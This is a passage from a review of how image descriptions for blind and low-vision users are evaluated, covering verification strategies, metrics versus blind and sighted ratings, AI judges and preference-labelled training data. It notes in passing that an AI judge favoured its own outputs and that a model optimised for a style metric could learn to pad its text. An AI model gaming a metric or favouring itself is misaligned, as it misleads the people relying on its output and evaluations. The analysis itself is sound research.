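People may also take more risks as they get used to a tool. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) treats the diary study as evidence that growing trust led participants to use the app when the stakes were high. The diary's figures support the claims that trust was high and that people asked about medicines and food safety, but they don't show that trust led people to ask those questions.

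### Checking a description without seeing the image

Blind people have several ways to check what software tells them, and each one misses certain errors.

Touch gives blind users a quick and private way to check some descriptions. If one model describes a medicine bottle as square and another describes it as round, someone holding the bottle can tell which is right. But they can't tell a tin of pears from a tin of peaches by touch. Garg and colleagues cite a study by Hong and Kacorri in which blind participants used an object recogniser on snacks, drinks and tinned food. The participants caught only about half of its errors, even with repeated attempts, possibly because many of the packages had similar shapes and sizes.

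Context can help blind users notice absurd mistakes. A blind person who hears that there is an accordion in the kitchen will probably suspect an error. Context does little to reveal that garlic powder has been described as turmeric, since a kitchen may well contain both, and the Twitter study showed that people can explain away even the mention of an out-of-place tennis racquet. Memory is sometimes a better guide. One of Garg's respondents caught an error when an app named a medicine that the person knew they had never had.

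A sighted helper can settle most visual questions, but has to be available and willing. The woman who checked photos with her daughter said her daughter answered with a weary "mooooommmmm." For medicines, some people avoid the problem by using ScripTalk, which reads prescription details from a radio tag on the packaging.

Many people also take another photo or try a second app. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated this comparison. Fifteen blind people, some with light perception, tried to find unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. For three images, they got one description. For another three, they got a list of nine descriptions, made by running three models three times each. For the last three, they got nine descriptions made the same way but merged into one text, with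 a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. Each column in the table below covers 45 attempts.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims caught | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims caught | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

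Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred the variations to a single description. The numbers overstate the improvement somewhat, because Chen and colleagues counted the errors people caught rather than the share they caught, and nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. They also chose hard images, for which lower trust was appropriate. The same display might make people doubt good descriptions of easy images.

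Disagreement between models is also an imperfect sign of error. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. In Garg's test, Gemini, Llama and Molmo all identified a 12-pack of Sprite Zero in a badly framed photo as Pepsi, and GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper. Someone who checked one app against another could easily have had the wrong drink confirmed.

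With only one description, participants had little except its style to judge it by. They cited missing detail for 13 of their 24 flags and tentative wording for five. One participant found the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although descriptions of that chart had some of the most factual errors. Huh and colleagues similarly found that blind evaluators trusted Gemini's short answers about VizWiz photos partly because the longer ones more often expressed uncertainty.

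Wording that stresses possible error can make blind readers more sceptical of a caption that doesn't fit, which protects them. But if raters score hedged descriptions lower, training on those preference labels will teach the model to sound certain.

### What each group can judge

Sighted raters with a clear photo can judge whether the visible details in a description are true. They are less reliable at noticing what is missing, and one remedy is to give them a correct description for comparison. In *PoSh* (2025), annotators get an image, a correct description and a machine-written one. They mark mistakes in the machine-written description, then the parts of the correct description that are missing from it. This makes omissions easier to find, provided that the correct description contains what a blind reader would want.

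Blind raters can judge whether a description told them what they needed, whether the details were useful, and how serious a mistake would be for them. They can also judge how confident the wording sounds and notice when a description contradicts itself or something they know. They can't reliably judge visual accuracy from a single description, so their overall preference reflects both how useful the description is to them and how accurate it seems.

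How well a user can judge a description's accuracy depends on the situation. A person with low vision may be able to read part of a label, and someone who bought the can may know more about it than a sighted rater looking at a blurry photo. The plane passenger, the lotion user and the person who called the pharmacy all became good judges of accuracy once they had acted on what they were told. A rating collected the next day can therefore take into account errors that the same person could not have detected when they first heard the description.

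## Whether automatic metrics follow sighted or blind ratings

An automatic metric scores descriptions without human raters, so developers can run it on every new version of a model, but people's judgments still affect the score. A reference-based metric compares the description with texts that people wrote for the same image, so the score depends on what those writers chose to mention. A referenceless metric doesn't need such texts, but it often relies on a model trained on pictures and text from the web, where most writers expect their readers to see the picture. Researchers decide which metrics to trust by checking them against human ratings, usually from sighted people. *ContextRef*, for example, combines sighted ratings with ten stress tests, such as altering the text or the image to see whether the score changes.

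A good result against sighted ratings guarantees little about blind ones. Suppose a metric has correlation $s$ with sighted ratings, and sighted and blind ratings have correlation $\rho$ with each other. The metric's correlation with blind ratings, $b$, can then lie anywhere in this range:

$$s\rho - \sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-\rho^2)} \;\le\; b \;\le\; s\rho + \sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-\rho^2)}$$

If $s$ is 0.7 and $\rho$ is 0.5, $b$ can be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. If the metric adds no information about blind ratings beyond what sighted ratings already contain, $b$ is $s\rho$, or 0.35. To narrow the range, researchers have to compare the metric with blind ratings directly.

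### Metrics that compare texts

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L come from research on machine translation and summarization. BLEU measures how many of a description's words, or sequences of up to four words, also appear in the references, and penalises descriptions shorter than the references. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and other forms of the same word, and takes their order into account. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the description and a reference contain in the same order, even if other words come in between.

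If the only reference for the photograph of the gazebo and the sculpture is "A gazebo with a domed roof in a park", then "A gazebo with a round roof in a park" scores 0.89 on BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, because eight of its nine words match. "In a park, a sculpture on a pedestal stands before a gazebo" scores 0.5, with six matches in twelve words. A blind reader of the article on sculpture needs the second description. If the reference had been written for that article, the scores would probably be reversed.

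Kapur and Kreiss (2024), in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences*, tested METEOR, ROUGE-L and four versions of BLEU against ratings from blind and sighted people. They reused the Wikipedia descriptions from the 2022 study, 68 of which both groups had rated. They scored each description using the others for the same image in the same article as references. All six metrics correlated more strongly with sighted ratings than with blind ratings, and the correlations with sighted ratings were more often significant.

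They then pooled the references for each image across its three articles, so a description written for the hairstyles article might be compared with references written for the advertising article. Pooling mostly lowered the metrics' correlations with blind ratings and raised those with sighted ratings, but not for every metric. METEOR and ROUGE-L correlated less with both groups' ratings, while BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 correlated more with both.

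Pooling also roughly triples the number of references, which can change the correlations by itself. Kapur and Kreiss tested this by varying the number of references from the same article. METEOR and ROUGE-L improved with more references, so their decline after pooling probably comes from mixing contexts. BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 got worse when the extra references came from the same article but better when they came from other articles. This pattern is hard to explain and may be noise.

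### How strong the evidence of bias is

Kapur and Kreiss call the metrics "significantly biased" in their conclusion but only "likely biased" in their discussion of limitations. The second is closer to what they found. They don't report a test of the difference between the sighted and blind correlations. A standard test for two correlations that share a variable, here the metric's score, is

$$Z = (z_S - z_B)\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2(1-\rho)\,h}}, \qquad z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

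The values $z_S$ and $z_B$ are transformed versions of the metric's correlations with sighted and blind ratings, $n$ is the number of descriptions, $\rho$ is again the correlation between the two groups, and $h$ is a correction close to 1. The difference is significant at the 5% level if $Z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 68 descriptions and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the two correlations have to differ by about 0.23, for example 0.42 against 0.19.

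Agreement among the six metrics is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because all six use the same descriptions, references and ratings, and four are versions of BLEU. The pooled analysis has 250 examples, but blind people rated only 68 descriptions.

Noise could also produce some of the gap. Each blind average comes from four people. The 59 sighted people rated 17 descriptions each, which gives an average of 3.7 ratings for each of the 272 descriptions, but the blind raters rated the 68 descriptions with the most sighted ratings. The sighted averages may therefore be more reliable, which would strengthen their correlations with the metrics. Suppose a metric's true correlation with each group's opinion is 0.4, and the averages have a reliability of 0.8 for sighted raters and 0.5 for blind raters. The observed correlations would be $0.4\sqrt{0.8} = 0.36$ and $0.4\sqrt{0.5}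 = 0.28$, even though the metric tracks both groups' opinions equally well.

Kapur and Kreiss suggest that the metrics' treatment of length may explain the bias. None of the six metrics correlated significantly with length, whereas blind people's overall ratings did. But length explains little of the variation in those ratings, so ignoring it would lower a metric's correlation with them only from 0.40 to 0.37, if the metric followed everything else equally well. Unless the gaps are tiny, there must be other causes.

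The references are another possible cause. They came from workers on Mechanical Turk, who were almost certainly sighted, since few blind people can use the site. The experiment therefore can't show whether the metrics' formulas favor descriptions that suit sighted readers or whether the scores reflect the choices of the sighted people who wrote the references. Scoring the same descriptions against references that blind readers had rated highly would help to separate the two. A developer who uses BLEU with references written by sighted people has the problem either way, but would need a new metric if the formula is at fault and only new references if it isn't. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* describes favoring sighted annotators' tastes as a common fault of reference-based metrics. That is plausible, but this experiment alone is too small to establish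 it.

### CLIPScore and SPURTS

CLIPScore doesn't need references. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers (vectors) and learns to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero:

$$\text{CLIPScore} = \max\left(\frac{v_{\text{image}} \cdot v_{\text{text}}}{|v_{\text{image}}|\,|v_{\text{text}}|},\ 0\right)$$

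Kreiss and colleagues found that CLIPScore is good at detecting whether a description belongs to an image. Its average fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when they paired descriptions with images at random. But it had no significant correlation with blind or sighted people's ratings on any question. If two descriptions both fit the picture, CLIPScore is almost no help in predicting which one either group will prefer.

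SPURTS, which scores a text's style without using the image, correlated with blind people's overall ratings but not with sighted people's. This correlation seems to mostly reflect length, because longer descriptions get higher SPURTS scores and blind raters liked longer descriptions. Length alone explained 15.2% of the variation in blind ratings, SPURTS alone 8%, and the two together 16.6%, so SPURTS added little. (The accessible version of the paper gives a correlation of up to 0.41, which would mean 17% rather than 8%, but the combined figure fits only the lower value.) SPURTS also tended to give higher scores to descriptions that blind raters thought contained more irrelevant information, so a model trained to maximise SPURTS scores could learn to pad its descriptions.

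### Adding context or a purpose

CLIPScore is computed from only the image and its description, so it gives the gazebo description the same score in every article. Kreiss and colleagues tried a version that sums two scores, one for how similar the description is to the article and one for how well it matches what the image adds to the article.

In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) changed the model instead. A caption accompanies an image that the reader can see, while a description replaces the image. One photograph in their data has the caption "jimi hendrix, fillmore east" with a date, and a description that mentions a black and white photograph and an electric guitar. CLIP scored the description higher for only 49.4% of images, about the same as guessing. Zur and colleagues tried four ways of retraining it on Concadia, a collection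 of 96,918 images with both kinds of text. The methods that best preserved CLIP's other abilities raised the figure to between 86% and 90%. The table gives the range of results for overall quality across the four methods.

| Raters | CLIPScore | With context added | With retrained CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Sighted, image hidden | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.22 |
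| Sighted, image shown | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.26 |

Adding context, which blind people had asked for in interviews, improved the match with sighted ratings more than with blind ones. Retraining improved the match about equally for blind people and sighted people who couldn't see the image, and less for sighted people who could. All of these differences are very uncertain because they are based on only 68 descriptions. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.29 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.49. Zur and colleagues give much narrower margins, but those cover only the variation between training runs. Their two results tables also disagree in places. For example, one gives 0.38 and the other 0.29 for the same method's correlation with blind ratings of imaginability.

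The retraining used texts that Wikipedia's editors had written for people who can't see the image. It used no ratings from blind people, yet the resulting metric followed blind ratings at least slightly better than before. Developers may be able to improve a metric by choosing texts written for people who can't see the image, even when the writers are sighted. The improvement is modest. At a correlation of 0.29, the metric would agree with the blind panel on about 59% of random pairs, compared with 67% for the sighted panel in the same study.

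Kapur and Kreiss, Zur and colleagues, and the original study all tested metrics on the same small sample, in which 16 blind and low-vision people rated 68 descriptions. Their results therefore don't independently confirm one another, and the sample becomes a less independent test each time a new metric is tuned to do well on it.

### Metrics for navigation

In *Can LVLMs and Automatic Metrics Capture Underlying Preferences*, the first version of their paper on descriptions for navigation, An, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested automatic metrics on ratings from the six blind and low-vision people in the first round of their user study. GPT-4o mini revised the drafts of the study's small open models, which were LLaVA-1.6, two versions of Qwen-VL, InternLM-XComposer2 and OpenFlamingo. Participants rated overall quality, sufficiency, conciseness, "afraidness" and "nonactionability", and low scores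 were good on the last two.

The test covered 98 rated descriptions. An and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently the metric and the raters order pairs of descriptions. A value of 1 means the order is always the same, and 0 is what chance would give. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. The average in the table covers the four specific questions, with the first two reversed so that higher is better.

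| Metric | Tau with overall rating | Tau with average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| CLIPScore with context | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| ImageReward | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| BLIP-S | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Eye4B-S | 0.10 | 0.15 |

ImageReward is a model trained on human preferences about generated images, and BLIP-S works like CLIPScore but with a different model. With 98 descriptions, a tau within about 0.13 of zero could easily be chance. BLIP-S orders 58% of pairs the same way as the average rating, which is some evidence that it follows that rating. Its 55% agreement with the overall rating is no clear evidence that it follows that one. There is no sign that the other existing metrics in the table follow either rating.

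The same metrics did well on older datasets with general human judgments. CLIPScore, for example, picked the correct caption over one with a planted error 87% of the time. An and colleagues conclude that existing metrics don't capture blind people's preferences, but the older datasets differ from theirs in much more than who rated them. The older datasets mostly contain short captions of ordinary photos. The navigation texts usually run to more than 248 tokens (words or pieces of words), and standard CLIP cuts off everything after 77. The researchers had also discarded descriptions that didn't fit the image, which is the kind of fault these metrics detect best. No sighted people rated the same texts, so the metrics might have matched sighted ratings just as poorly.

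The team made its own metric, Eye4B-S, by retraining BLIP-S on about 11,200 examples. The researchers labelled text from three small models as good and text from GPT-4o mini as bad, because the six participants had mostly preferred the small models. No blind people labelled the examples. This trains the metric to identify which model wrote a text, which may have little to do with why the participants liked it. Eye4B-S performed no better than BLIP-S.

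The second version of the paper, retitled *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions*, emphasizes the participants more and the metrics less. It keeps the conclusion about metrics and leaves AI judges to future work. It also moves one awkward result from the main text to an appendix. After the first round, the researchers rewrote the prompts to produce concise descriptions in a fixed template, as participants had requested. Four people then compared these with the earlier style. One chose the template in 22 of 24 comparisons, another split almost evenly, and the other two chose the old style 17 times each. The case for a fixed template is therefore weaker than participants' interview comments suggest.

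Those comparisons also show a limit on how well a metric can match participants' choices. Two participants who judged the same set had a kappa of 0.38. The two who judged the other set had a kappa of 0, meaning they agreed only as often as chance would predict, so no single score could match both people's choices.

### AI judges tested against blind raters

An AI judge is a general-purpose model that developers instruct to grade texts. It can read long descriptions and follow detailed criteria, so it avoids some of CLIPScore's limitations. But *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* argues that existing judges don't consistently match blind users' preferences, because the available test data lack ratings for what these users need when navigating.

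Tests from 2026 give mixed results. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on tasks assisting visually impaired people. The best, GPT-5.4, correctly diagnosed a response's single fault only 52.6% of the time, and it favored its own output at a rate of 94.2%. The diagnosis score measures fault-finding, which is a different ability from predicting what blind people like. Newer models may do better.

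*Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* reports more encouraging results. Its scores for audio description, several of which come from AI judges, correlate significantly with ratings from both sighted raters and seven blind and low-vision participants. It also cites *VideoA11y*, which found that AI judges' assessments agreed with those of blind people for ten-second clips. A significant correlation can still be weak, and neither result shows how often a judge would pick the text a particular blind listener prefers.

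In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) measured how often automatic metrics agree with blind and low-vision raters about audio descriptions of university lectures. Four raters in Switzerland each judged the same 400 pairs of descriptions, 250 of which differed in only one respect, such as length, terminology or faithfulness to the slide. The raters agreed with one another 64.1% of the time. Judge-based metrics matched individual raters on 54% to 77% of pairs, and the older metric chrF, which compares runs of characters with reference texts, matched them on 58% to 66%.

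Some judges therefore predicted a blind person's choices as well as another blind person did, or better. Others did little better than chance, since a score of 54% on 400 pairs has a confidence interval from about 49% to 59%. Psychias and Gao say a good metric should beat chance for every rater. This is sensible because a high average can hide one person whom the metric doesn't serve at all. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) also warns against reducing evaluation to a single number, and proposes estimating how hard each description is to judge and how reliable each human or AI rater is. It measures reliability against experts, but the same method could use blind raters.

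The judges did much better at checking descriptions against rules. Psychias and Gao compiled 45 rules, mostly from professional guidelines, and GPT-5.5 identified the description that followed them in 88.3% of the controlled pairs that it decided. But blind raters didn't always prefer the description that followed the rules, and the mismatch was greatest for length. The rules limit length so that a description fits into the lecturer's pauses, half of which lasted no more than half a second. Part of the mismatch may have arisen because the raters heard each description on its own, where a long one couldn't overlap with the lecturer's speech.

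## Training models and AI judges on labels from sighted raters

Preference labels can change what a model writes, while a metric only scores descriptions. Two projects by overlapping teams, mostly at the South Korean university KAIST, relied on sighted raters to build AI for blind and low-vision users. Sightation, the dataset from Kang and colleagues, is used to train models to describe school diagrams. VL-Guide, from *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, is a dataset and an AI judge for descriptions that help people get around. The Sightation team asked blind people to rate the trained models' descriptions at the end of the project, while the VL-Guide team consulted blind people at the start to find out which criteria mattered.

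### Building 16,000 preference pairs

Kang and colleagues started with about 5,000 school science diagrams. GPT-4o mini and a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL each described every diagram twice. For the plain description, the model had only the diagram. For the guided one, it first wrote about six questions and answers about the diagram, then used them to write the description. The prompt for the questions mentioned blind and low-vision users who would rely on the text, but the prompt for the description didn't. In one example, about the tilt of the Earth's axis, the plain description had 180 words and the guided one had 113.

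Thirty sighted people, recruited through an online forum, then labelled 1,000 of the diagrams, usually three people to a diagram. For each diagram, they chose the better of the two GPT-4o mini descriptions and the better of the two Qwen descriptions. They rated all four from 1 to 5 for factuality, informativeness, succinctness and diversity (whether the text helps the reader understand the diagram in several ways). They also copied out the best sentence from each description.

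The instructions explained that the project was for blind and low-vision (BLV) people, but that this stage would measure how well models assist sighted users. Annotators could choose a winner based on their general impression. They therefore reported their own preferences, whereas Salisbury and colleagues had asked crowd workers to predict what visually impaired people would find helpful.

Four descriptions of a diagram make six possible pairs, and the team added many more by deleting sentences.

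| Pair | Number | Which text counts as preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and guided text from the same model | 2,000 | The one most annotators chose |
| Texts from different models | 4,000 | The one with the higher average rating |
| Two shortened copies of one text | 10,000 | The copy that keeps the best sentence and loses another at random |

Only one pair in eight records a direct choice between two texts, and a 2–1 vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Nobody compared the shortened copies, which make up most of the dataset. When annotators picked the best sentences in a description, they tended to choose ones from the beginning or end. Kang and colleagues attribute this to people giving too much weight to whatever comes first or last, but opening sentences also tend to name the subject and closing ones to sum up. Many of the rejected copies lack their opening or ending, so the training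 partly teaches a model to write an introduction and a conclusion.

The published paper contradicts itself about who chose the best sentences. The main text says the sighted annotators did, but an appendix says blind annotators did after listening to the descriptions. The appendix is probably wrong, because only the sighted annotators' instructions include this task. The pairs also required up to three choices for each of about 4,000 descriptions, far more than the eight blind teachers could have supplied with 80 descriptions each. If the appendix is wrong, no blind person supplied any of the labels behind the 16,000 pairs.

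### What the teachers rated

Kang and colleagues trained two smaller versions of Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion (2B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 4,000 descriptions of other diagrams, written by GPT-4o mini and the 72B model, and then applied DPO with the 16,000 pairs. They adjusted all of the 2B model's parameters, but only a small set of parameters added to the 7B model.

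Seventeen teachers from schools for the visually impaired evaluated the results. Nine were sighted, and eight were blind or had low vision (BLV), all with the most severe grade of impairment. The sighted teachers saw each diagram with two descriptions and rated the same four qualities as the annotators, plus usefulness to BLV people. The BLV teachers judged the text alone, rating its succinctness, its diversity, and its usefulness as a summary, for multiple-choice questions, and for open-ended questions.

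All three groups rated descriptions by GPT-4o mini, so their ratings can be compared. Each cell gives the average for plain descriptions, then for guided ones.

| Quality | Sighted annotators | Sighted teachers | Blind teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succinctness | 3.56, 4.04 | 2.78, 3.53 | 2.43, 2.55 |
| Diversity | 3.88, 3.69 | 3.18, 3.08 | 3.23, 3.15 |
| Factuality | 4.13, 4.09 | 3.35, 3.30 | |
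| Informativeness | 4.37, 4.03 | 3.43, 3.43 | |
| Useful to BLV people | | 3.35, 3.40 | |
| Useful as a summary | | | 2.95, 3.33 |
| Useful for multiple-choice questions | | | 3.20, 3.28 |
| Useful for open-ended questions | | | 2.88, 3.13 |

On the two qualities that all three groups rated, they agreed that the guided texts were more succinct and slightly less diverse. But succinctness scores rose by 0.48 among the annotators, 0.75 among the sighted teachers and only 0.12 among the blind teachers, who still rated the guided texts below the midpoint of the scale. The blind teachers may have been stricter because a listener can't skim. A developer with only the sighted scores would conclude that the guide had largely fixed the wordiness.

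The annotators' overall average hardly changed, from 3.98 to 3.96, because the guided texts lost in informativeness what they gained in succinctness. The blind teachers, however, scored the guided texts higher on four of the five qualities they rated. An average of four sighted ratings can therefore hide an improvement that matters to blind readers, because nobody asked the annotators about usefulness. Averages like these determined the preferred text in each of the 4,000 pairs from different models.

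### Effects of training on the two models

Kang and colleagues report the blind teachers' ratings of the trained models as effect sizes:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the average ratings of the new and old descriptions, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, pooled across both sets. An effect of 1 means the averages differ by one standard deviation. In the table, "Training" compares a trained model with its untrained version, either both with the guide or both without it. "Training and guide" compares the trained model with the guide to the untrained model without it.

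| Quality | 2B: training, no guide | 2B: training, guide in both | 2B: training and guide | 7B: training, no guide | 7B: training, guide in both | 7B: training and guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succinctness | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 | 1.69 |
| Diversity | 0.87 | 1.08 | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Summary | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Multiple-choice | 0.29 | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.54 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
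| Open-ended | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.76 | −0.74 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

For the 2B model, training improved the average with or without the guide. For the 7B model, training without the guide made descriptions less useful for both kinds of question, and when the trained and untrained versions both had the guide, training changed the average by only 0.01. The 7B model's improvement of 0.58 therefore seems to come from the guide rather than the sighted labels. Training and the guide together also made the 2B model's descriptions much more interpretive (an effect of 1.08) and the 7B model's much less so (−2.38). In Lundgard and Satyanarayan's study of charts, most blind readers objected to interpretation. If the models had learned from the labels what blind readers generally want, their descriptions should at least have changed in the same direction.

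The paper's introduction claims a much larger benefit, that preference training raised the 2B model's usefulness, as rated by the BLV group, by an average of 1.67 standard deviations. In the table, the three usefulness effects for that model average 0.50 without the guide, 0.48 with the guide in both versions, and 0.32 for training and guide together. No single usefulness effect is above 1.01. The number closest to 1.67 is 1.69, for the 7B model's succinctness. The discrepancy was already in Kang and colleagues' March 2025 preprint, which has the same claim and the same effect sizes.

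Even the smaller figures are uncertain. The blind teachers' averages are consistent with 40 ratings per set of descriptions, and each teacher received 40 diagrams, so a single teacher may have rated each set, and a different teacher could have produced a different result. With 40 ratings on each side, the standard error of an effect size is about $\sqrt{2/40} = 0.22$, so any effect between −0.44 and 0.44 could be due to chance. More than half of the effects on individual qualities in the table fall within that range.

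The raw averages also cast doubt on the reported effects of training. Without the guide, the untrained 2B model averaged 3.18 for diversity and the trained one averaged 2.03, yet the paper reports the effect of training as an improvement of 0.87. Kang and colleagues warn readers to compare raw averages only within a pair of sets that teachers rated together, which suggests that different teachers rated different pairs. But the effects of training compare sets from different pairs, and the paper doesn't explain how it allows for this. Dividing by a standard deviation wouldn't correct for one teacher being stricter than another.

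The teachers also never rated a model that had only been trained to imitate the larger models' descriptions, so some of the benefit of training could come from that first stage rather than from the preference pairs.

### When blind and sighted teachers disagreed

Two comparisons avoid the problem of different raters, because teachers rated both descriptions of each diagram. Each compares a smaller model that had training and the guide with a larger model that had neither. The larger model's average comes first.

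| Rating | 72B against trained 7B | 7B against trained 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Blind teachers: summary | 3.95, 4.30 | 3.85, 4.13 |
| Blind teachers: multiple-choice | 3.70, 4.55 | 4.53, 4.58 |
| Blind teachers: open-ended | 3.70, 4.45 | 4.23, 4.35 |
| Sighted teachers: useful to BLV people | 3.35, 2.98 | 4.65, 4.28 |
| Sighted teachers: factuality | 3.30, 3.28 | 4.75, 4.50 |
| AI judge: average | 4.10, 3.65 | 3.92, 3.55 |

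Blind teachers found the smaller model's descriptions more useful in both comparisons, by a wide margin in the first. Sighted teachers who work with blind students every day expected them to be less useful. These results are better evidence for the training method than the effect sizes are, though much of the benefit may come from the guide. They are also evidence against asking sighted experts to estimate what helps blind readers. In the second comparison, the sighted teachers may have marked the smaller model down partly for errors that the blind teachers couldn't detect, but factuality hardly differed in the first.

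The AI judge, a VLM called QVQ-72B-Preview, agreed with the sighted teachers both times. Kang and colleagues conclude that even a strong VLM fails to capture blind people's perspective. But their prompt didn't mention blind readers. They instructed the judge to act as an experienced educator and score the four qualities that sighted annotators had rated.

How could sighted people's labels produce descriptions that blind people like, when sighted people are poor at predicting which ones those are? One possibility is that the sighted labels contain many errors that cancel out. Suppose blind users would choose text $A$ over $B$ with probability $p$, and each sighted label differs from the choice a blind user would make with probability $e$, regardless of what the texts contain. The share of labels for $A$ is then

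$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = \frac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, most labels still favor the text that blind users prefer. If $p$ is 0.7 and $e$ is 0.2, the share of labels favoring that text is 0.62, and training still moves the model in the right direction, but less strongly. The argument fails when the errors depend on content, as with the commentary that sighted readers of charts liked more than blind readers did.

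### Turning blind users' criteria into sighted checks

*Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* started from blind people's ratings in the eight-person user study that An and colleagues also describe. The researchers considered it unsafe and impractical to collect thousands of ratings from blind people as they moved around, and they recognised that sighted annotators can't report how frightened a blind person would feel. They therefore replaced the two criteria that depended most on a blind person's experience with four that someone could check against a photo.

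| Criterion in the study with blind people | Criterion for sighted annotators |
|---|---|
| Fear | Safety; absence of hallucination |
| Actionability | Accuracy of directions; accuracy of distances |
| Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Conciseness | Conciseness |
| Overall quality | Overall quality |

Twenty-five sighted annotators applied these criteria to 2,112 answers that three small VLMs had written and GPT-4o mini had revised, with two or three annotators scoring each answer. For directions, an answer started at 5 and lost a point for each of the first three mistakes. For safety, an answer got 5 if every action was safe and feasible, 4 if it included generic advice such as watching out for cars, and 3 if it told the user to look at something. The lower score for generic advice reflects a complaint from the blind participants, who found GPT-4o mini's generic warnings unhelpful.

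However, replacing fear with safety changes the criterion. An accurate warning about a steep drop makes an answer safer but may also make it more frightening, while an answer that leaves out the drop may be reassuring. Safety is the better thing to measure for someone about to walk. The annotators also found problems that blind participants could hardly have detected from the text. They marked nearly 1,000 answers as containing hallucinations, although that label also covered repetition, irrelevant details and steps in the wrong order. Models sometimes gave directions from the wrong viewpoint, such as "8 o'clock" for something at the user's 10 o'clock. A blind person who followed that direction would turn too far, and might have had no reason to doubt it beforehand.

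The case for sighted annotators is weaker for sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality, because sighted and blind raters' scores on these criteria seem to mean different things. Sufficiency had a correlation of 0.85 with overall quality in the sighted annotations, against 0.33 in the blind participants' ratings. The gap is large, although averaging two or three annotators would raise the sighted correlation somewhat, and the two groups rated different answers. Sighted annotators seem to have treated a good answer as one that left nothing out, while blind participants' overall ratings depended much more on other things.

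The annotators also rewrote faulty answers to meet all seven criteria. The researchers paired 722 of these rewrites with model answers that had scored below 2.5, and labelled the rewrite as preferred. As with most of Sightation's pairs, the way the researchers built the pair determined which answer won. An AI judge that chooses the rewrites has learned to recognise a sighted person's corrections, which are probably more accurate but may not present the information the way a blind user would want it.

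### Requests that the annotators rejected

The answers in VL-Guide respond to requests for help with tasks such as entering a particular shop or sitting on a kitchen chair. GPT-4o mini generated 8,149 of these requests for 1,150 photos. Twenty-four sighted annotators then decided whether a blind user would plausibly make each one, and could suggest others. After further checks, 4,979 requests remained.

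Two annotators judged each request and agreed 62% of the time, barely more than chance. Most annotators accepted between 60% and 80% of requests, and two people who each accepted 70% at random would agree $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. Even with detailed instructions, the sighted annotators evidently had little shared idea of what a blind person would ask.

The researchers told annotators to reject requests that depend on colour or sound, for the questionable reason that these are "difficult for a BLV person to perceive". Many blind people rely on sound to cross a road. People often ask an assistant about colour because they can't see it, as the VizWiz questions show, and many people with low vision can see some colours. GPT-4o mini's instructions also ruled out colour, yet the researchers' examples of good requests included "Pick up the red fruits".

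The researchers also left colour out of the answers, which is easier to justify. Telling someone with no sight to turn left at the red door doesn't help them find the door. But a person who asks for the red fruit needs the software to recognise red, and can then follow directions that mention only position. People should therefore be able to mention colour in their questions, even if the answers leave it out.

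Another instruction told annotators to avoid requests that were "out of context", such as "enjoy nature". A separate list of bad examples for GPT-4o mini included enjoying the scenery of the street, labelled uninformative. The researchers wanted requests about mobility, so they had reason to exclude sightseeing. But blind people also walk for pleasure, and Stangl and colleagues' participants wanted to know about the scenery when planning a trip. The list also included looking in a mirror, on the grounds that blind users can't see themselves. But VizWiz users asked whether their clothes matched, and an assistant with a camera could answer that from a reflection.

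Blind participants later checked the quality of the generated requests. The researchers had them verify requests rather than write them so that everyone could judge answers to the same requests. This check can identify unnatural requests, but it can't recover any natural requests that a rule has already removed. A model or judge developed on the remaining requests has little chance to learn how to handle the removed ones, and a test built from those remaining requests won't reveal the problem.

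### An AI judge trained on another model's scores

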